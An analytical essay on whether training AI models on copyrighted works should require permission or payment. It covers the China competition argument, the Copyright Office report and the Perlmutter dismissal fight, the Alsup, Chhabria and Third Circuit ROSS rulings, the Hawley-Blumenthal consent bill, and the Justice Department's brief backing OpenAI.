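Trump's remark is misleading about Chinese law. When he spoke, China's rules on public generative AI services, in force since August 2023, required providers to train on data from lawful sources and not to infringe intellectual property rights. China's copyright statute contained no general exception for commercial AI training.

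Enforcement has been less strict. In a case about Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, courts in Hangzhou held an AI platform liable in 2024 for helping its users produce infringing images, but they were more lenient about training itself. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese developer, wrote in a technical paper that year that it had used e-books from Anna's Archive, a pirate library. Trump was probably roughly right about what Chinese companies do. But Meta and Anthropic had also taken books from pirate libraries, so American developers were hardly losing because they respected copyright more.

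Trump's demand for "the same set of rules" has better support in the fact that copyright is territorial, as Grossman notes. An American licensing rule would not govern training in China, but models trained there can still compete in the United States. According to Sacra, the American coding company Cursor built its Composer 2.5 model on Kimi K2.5, a model with downloadable weights from the Chinese company Moonshot, and American hosting firms offer Kimi K2.5's successor, Kimi K3. A licence fee that only American developers pay would put them at some disadvantage against these models.

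#### How much payment would slow American firms

For books, the disadvantage of paying looks small. Anthropic agreed to its $1.5 billion settlement in September 2025, and its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $33.2 billion, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier. This shows that a company can face a very large copyright bill and still grow very fast, though the settlement may have slowed Anthropic, since the money could have bought computing capacity. Other developers kept signing licensing deals during the same race, which they would hardly have done if each payment seriously endangered them.

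AI companies do compete on price, though. Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. A company under that pressure will notice an extra cost of several billion dollars, even if it survives.

Requiring consent for everything on the web could hurt developers far more than having to pay for books. They would lose most of their training text, while rivals abroad would keep it. Thousands of negotiations would also slow them down in the race, even if each one cost little. The China argument is therefore weak against paying identifiable owners but fairly strong against universal consent, where it depends on the practical objection.

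#### Whether winning would justify the loss

Financial accounts can't settle the claim about China. Grossman asks what winning would mean. The United States won the space race in 1969, she writes, "and then for 50 years nothing happened". This is a good reply to the Action Plan's introduction, which compares AI to that race, but it doesn't answer the security argument. A country can gain from better cyber defences or weapons without winning a race, and so can a rival.

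The Copyright Alliance argues that creative work is part of the national strength that the race is supposed to protect. It quotes the Plan's statement that high-quality data is "a national strategic asset" and cites an industry estimate that the core copyright industries added more than $2 trillion to the U.S. economy in 2023 and employed 11.6 million people. Those industries include software, so the total overstates what novelists and musicians have at stake. The Alliance also warns that models will deteriorate if people stop creating and developers train on other models' output. In the experiments behind this warning, researchers trained models on such output indiscriminately. Developers can choose their data more carefully, but they still need new human work on at least some subjects, such as current events.

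Even if winning is worth more than everything creators would lose, it doesn't follow that creators should bear the loss. The government also wants American AI to have chips and electricity, and it expects somebody to pay for them. If the whole country benefits from an AI lead, it could compensate authors out of public money or let developers pass the cost on to their customers. Anyone who wants to exempt developers from paying has to explain why creators, unlike other suppliers, should contribute for free. Turkewitz has a harder case to make because he defends a right to refuse, which is more difficult to justify in a real emergency than a right to be paid.

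## Who decides whether training needs permission

Only Congress can amend the Copyright Act, and only judges can decide whether a company has violated it, so neither the Action Plan nor the President's speech changed developers' legal obligations. The executive branch can still influence whether training needs permission by proposing legislation and arguing its view in other people's lawsuits, and the Trump administration has done both. It has also tried to replace the official who advises Congress on copyright.

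### The Copyright Office

Shira Perlmutter, the Register of Copyrights, runs the Copyright Office within the Library of Congress. On 9 May 2025, about eleven weeks before the Action Plan came out, her office released a pre-publication version of its report on AI training. She and her staff expected training on a large and varied collection to be transformative in many cases. But they thought a company goes beyond fair use if it copies vast numbers of works, especially from pirate sites, to make commercial output that competes with them.

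They rejected the comparison with human learning, partly because a reader remembers a book imperfectly while a developer makes exact copies. They also accepted a theory of harm called market dilution. Suppose a model helps people publish thousands of romance novels a month, none of which copies a line from an existing book. Under this theory, if human romance writers then sell fewer books, those lost sales count against the developer in the fourth fair use factor, the effect on the market. Much of the legal dispute is now about this theory.

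The Office still did not go nearly as far as Turkewitz's rule. It considered some training without permission lawful and advised letting voluntary licensing grow without government intervention for now.

The administration tried to dismiss Perlmutter the day after the report appeared. It had already removed Carla Hayden, the Librarian of Congress, and on 12 May it named Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche as acting Librarian. Perlmutter sued, arguing that Blanche's appointment was improper and that he had no power to remove a legislative branch official, according to Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job* (2026). The federal appeals court in Washington let her stay in office while the case continued. On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court refused to overturn that decision, in a two-sentence order that was "not a ruling on the merits". The administration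 has since returned to the appeals court to seek her removal, according to Law360's *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*.

The timing suggests that Trump fired Perlmutter, or tried to, because of the report, but he removed Hayden before it came out and may have wanted control of the Library anyway. The Office's opinion on fair use isn't binding, whoever wins the lawsuit. Judges may find it persuasive, but since a 2024 Supreme Court decision they no longer have to defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute.

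### Two judges in California

In June 2025, two federal judges in San Francisco ruled on AI training within two days of each other. Both ruled for the developer, but their reasoning differed so much that authors gained an argument despite losing both cases.

Judge William Alsup ruled in a suit by three authors against Anthropic that training was fair use, calling it "spectacularly" transformative. He compared the authors' complaint about competition to complaining that schools create more competing books by teaching children to write well. The authors had not alleged that Claude gave users infringing copies of their work. Alsup held separately that fair use did not cover Anthropic's building a permanent library of pirated books. That part of the case led to the $1.5 billion settlement, which also kept an appeals court from reviewing his ruling on training.

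Judge Vince Chhabria, who heard a suit by thirteen authors against Meta, thought the comparison with schoolchildren was poor because a model, unlike a child who learns to write, lets anybody generate countless competing books. He accepted the dilution theory and wrote that developers "will generally need to pay copyright holders". Meta won because the plaintiffs had barely raised the theory and had brought almost no evidence for it. Chhabria was also unpersuaded that requiring payment would stop the technology. He reasoned that if companies expect to earn billions from their models and need the books as badly as they say, they will find a way to pay for them.

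The judges therefore disagreed about whether competition from works that copy nothing can count as market harm. But neither accepted a lost fee for a training licence as harm in itself, which hurts copyright owners. They rejected that claim as circular, because an owner loses a fee only if the law entitles her to charge one. The same circularity weakens Turkewitz's treaty argument, and citing more licensing deals would not fix it.

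### The first appeals ruling

*Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* began before ChatGPT existed. Westlaw, Thomson Reuters's legal research service, shows short summaries called headnotes above each judicial opinion. ROSS, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine to answer legal questions asked in plain language with passages from the opinions. To train it, ROSS's contractors wrote about 25,000 memos, each with a question and four to six passages graded by how well they answered it. The contractors based thousands of the questions on Westlaw's headnotes.

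Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model* describes how the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, first left most of the case to a jury, then postponed the trial two days before it was due to start, and in February 2025 reversed himself on nearly every issue. He held that ROSS had infringed copyright in 2,243 headnotes and had harmed both Westlaw's market and a potential market for AI training data. The finding about training data conflicts with what the California judges later said about lost licence fees. Bibas conceded that "the controlling law is unclear" and sent the case up for early appeal.

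The Third Circuit, a federal appeals court, agreed with him on 29 September 2026. In *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) wrote for the three judges that this was "no more than an ordinary copyright case". ROSS wanted to compete directly with Westlaw and used Westlaw's material for a very similar purpose. It advertised against Westlaw and charged similar prices, and some law firms switched to it.

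ROSS's best argument was that its customers never saw a headnote, because the system used headnotes only in training and returned only public court opinions. As Brinsa (2026) explains in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, the judges allowed that training might make the purpose slightly different, but they looked at what the training was for. Westlaw's headnotes help people find law, and so did ROSS's product, which made the copying "minimally transformative, at best". ROSS could have written its questions from ten million free opinions but used the headnotes because that was quicker, and the judges wrote that "unlike necessity, ease is not a justification for copying."

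It is uncertain how far this extends to ChatGPT. The judges stressed that ROSS's system wrote nothing of its own. A chatbot also has many purposes, and summarising this morning's news is much closer to what a newspaper does than editing an email is. A developer can also argue that its model needs huge quantities of text to learn grammar and facts, which nobody owns, whereas ROSS had a free substitute for what it took. But a judge who follows the Third Circuit will have to consider what a model is for, and can't rely only on the fact that training happens out of sight.

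Reactions to the ruling split along the usual lines. Madigan's title gives the Copyright Alliance's reading: *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (2026). Authors Alliance, a group of authors who favour wide access to knowledge, called the ruling a disservice to fair use in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026). It also argued that the judges had misapplied merger, the doctrine that denies protection to wording when an idea can be put in only a few ways. ROSS plans to ask the Supreme Court to review the decision, according to PayAuthors' *ROSS Intelligence reportedly plans to ask the Supreme Court to review* (2026).

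### Congress

Congress could settle the question for every developer at once, whereas judges decide one case at a time. Senator Hawley chaired a hearing on AI companies' use of pirated works on 16 July 2025, a week before Trump's speech. He called that use the largest theft of intellectual property in American history. The novelist David Baldacci testified, as did Edward Lee, a law professor more sympathetic to the developers.

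Hawley and Senator Blumenthal introduced their consent bill five days later. It would create a separate right to sue without changing the fair use section of the Copyright Act, so a developer could presumably be liable under the bill even where its training is fair use. Owners would get much of what Turkewitz wants without having to win the argument about transformative use. The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee, and it has not become law. If Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

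The dispute over training doesn't follow party lines, since Hawley belongs to the President's own party.

### The recommendations of March 2026

The White House returned to copyright in March 2026, when it published legislative recommendations titled *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. Unlike the Action Plan, they deal with creators directly. They include protection against AI output that infringes creators' work, and a federal law against unauthorised digital replicas of a person's voice or likeness, which would matter to the singers the Plan left out.

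The administration said that training does not, in its view, infringe copyright, but it left the question to the courts. It also encouraged Congress to consider a law enabling collective licensing, but added that the law should not address when or whether a developer needs a licence. That condition takes away most of the copyright owners' bargaining power. If training is fair use, a developer can decline to negotiate with a group of ten thousand novelists and train on their books anyway. The novelists could then sell only extras, such as clean files or early access to new work.

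### The Justice Department's brief

Less than six months later, the government backed OpenAI in court. The Department of Justice addressed its *Statement of Interest of the United States* (2026), dated 1 September, to Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, who is hearing the *New York Times*' suit against OpenAI together with related cases by authors and other publishers. A federal statute lets the Department put the government's interests before any court. Insurance Journal's *US Government Backs OpenAI in New York Times Copyright Case* (2026) notes that the brief has only advisory weight and appears to be the government's first in the AI training cases.

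The lawyers begin with national security and the need to stay ahead of foreign adversaries. Their legal argument starts from the premise that copyright exists to benefit the public and rewards authors as a means to that end. They then divide a developer's work into collecting texts, training on them and producing output, and say that judges must assess each use separately. They defend only the training, so a developer who downloaded pirated books, or whose model reproduces articles, would have to justify those acts on other grounds.

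The lawyers argue that training is "extraordinarily transformative" because a newspaper publishes an article to inform its readers, while OpenAI copies it so that a model can learn the statistical patterns of language. They rely on *Google v. Oracle*, a 2021 case in which the Supreme Court let Google copy computer code because it used the code to build a new platform for programmers. They deal with the second and third fair use factors in a footnote. They say that copying whole articles matters little because the important question is how much of an article reaches the public, and training doesn't show the public any of it.

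The lawyers spend most of their remaining argument attacking the theory of market dilution. They argue that copyright protects an author's wording, so only a use that offers the public a substitute for that wording can cause the harm the statute means. A writer who loses sales to someone else's new spy novel has no claim against its author, because nobody owns the genre. They call Chhabria's reasoning "deeply flawed" and say that the Copyright Office's similar view deserves no deference, mentioning in passing that the Register is challenging her removal. They also say that, by Chhabria's logic, Joan Didion should have owed Ernest Hemingway something every time she published, because as a teenager she typed out his stories to learn how the sentences worked.

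The point about wording is strong, because copyright has never protected styles or genres. The Didion example is weaker, because Chhabria was worried about volume, and one novelist who studied Hemingway can't flood a market.

A larger difficulty is that the lawyers apply the line between training and output inconsistently. They call training transformative because of what the finished model can do, such as translating a passage or writing a skit, and they list stories, songs and film scripts among the public benefits. All of these are outputs. But on market harm, they say that future outputs are "simply not relevant" to the training. Separating the two uses would exclude both the benefits and the harm, so they need the rule about substitution to justify counting only the benefits. The Third Circuit's method doesn't fit the separation well either. ROSS had pointed the judges to the Department's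 statement, and Thomson Reuters replied that the statement did not support ROSS, as Law360's *Thomson Reuters Says DOJ AI Stance Doesn't Back Ross* reports. The judges ruled against ROSS later that month.

The President had said that paying for everything was "not doable", but the lawyers are more careful. In another footnote, they take "no position" on whether licensing would be financially or logistically feasible, and claim only that it would hamper innovation and put American companies at a disadvantage. They also acknowledge that publishers already sell developers access to paywalled and real-time material. Their policy argument relies more on competition, since they argue that only the largest technology companies might be able to afford the fees.

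#### Responses to the brief

Not everyone who supports the brief likes the Justice Department, which wrote it. In *The DOJ’s AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct*, published on the technology blog Techdirt, Masnick (2026) agrees with the legal analysis and thinks the argument about competition is the most important part. He calls the national security argument "pretty weak" and unnecessary, because the case for fair use doesn't depend on beating anybody. He also expects judges to be sceptical of the Department because, in his view, it has lost its credibility in other cases. Sag, the law professor who doubts that developers could license the whole web, wrote that the Department "Mostly Gets It Right" and later filed his own brief.

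The Electronic Frontier Foundation had independently reached the same conclusion in *EFF to Courts* (Noble and McSherry, 2026), written on 31 August, the day before the Department filed. Noble and McSherry compare the alarm about AI to earlier alarms about the player piano, the camera and the video recorder, none of which destroyed the art it threatened. They also warn that dilution would give publishers a veto over any expression that might compete with a work they own, in a passage quoted in Walled Culture's *US government argues that fair use applies to OpenAI’s training of LLMs* (2026).

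That warning goes a little too far. Chhabria's theory applies to a developer who copied the works to build a competing product, so it wouldn't let a publisher stop a novelist who had only read them. The historical comparison is also imperfect, because a video recorder could copy films but not make them, while the fear about AI is that it also makes the new work.

The Copyright Alliance and the *Times* reject this argument. According to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), the newspaper argues that OpenAI's products substitute for its journalism, and that Stein should follow the Supreme Court and the Second Circuit, the appeals court above him, over recent lower court rulings. Doing so would weaken Alsup's decision somewhat, but it might not win the case for the *Times*, because the government's brief also relies heavily on a Second Circuit precedent, the 2015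 ruling that let Google scan millions of books for a search tool.

Evidence may matter as much as precedent, since Meta won largely because the plaintiffs lacked evidence. In October 2026 the plaintiffs in the OpenAI litigation withdrew a key study after OpenAI complained that their lawyers had paid for it without saying so. This account comes from OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, a page the company maintains to present its side of the case.

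### An obstacle, or one side of an open question?

In arguing that a national goal must not obstruct the owner's decision, Turkewitz implicitly accuses the government of regarding creators' rights mainly as an obstacle. The brief's opening pages fit that charge fairly well. The lawyers say there that rules which make it much harder to build an AI industry threaten national security, and that foreign rivals are "not so encumbered". They say licence fees work mainly as "large subsidies for old mainstream media companies". A payment is a subsidy only if the recipient had no right to it, so by calling the fees subsidies, the lawyers assume what they set out to prove.

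The legal analysis makes a different kind of argument from the security one. In the earlier example of the factory and the neighbour's field, the security argument is that the company badly needs the field, whereas the fair use argument is that the boundary never ran where the neighbour thinks it did. Someone who fully respects property can hold that view, and Alsup reached it without appealing to national security. The Department also leaves owners free to sue over piracy and over output that copies their work. In its legal analysis, the government is taking one side of a question that judges have answered both ways.

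The administration's position on who should decide is harder to defend. In March it said the courts should settle the matter. It could then properly argue for an answer in court, and Lowenstein Sandler's *US Government Backs Fair Use for AI Training in OpenAI Copyright Litigation* describes the brief as a policy debate turned into a litigation position. But the Department also told Stein that elected representatives are best placed to rewrite copyright principles for the new technology, after the White House had told those representatives that a licensing law should not address when a developer needs a licence. A songwriter who wants a consent rule would therefore be sent to Congress, which the White House has asked to leave the question alone. The March recommendations soften this slightly by asking Congress to keep monitoring whether creators need further legislation.
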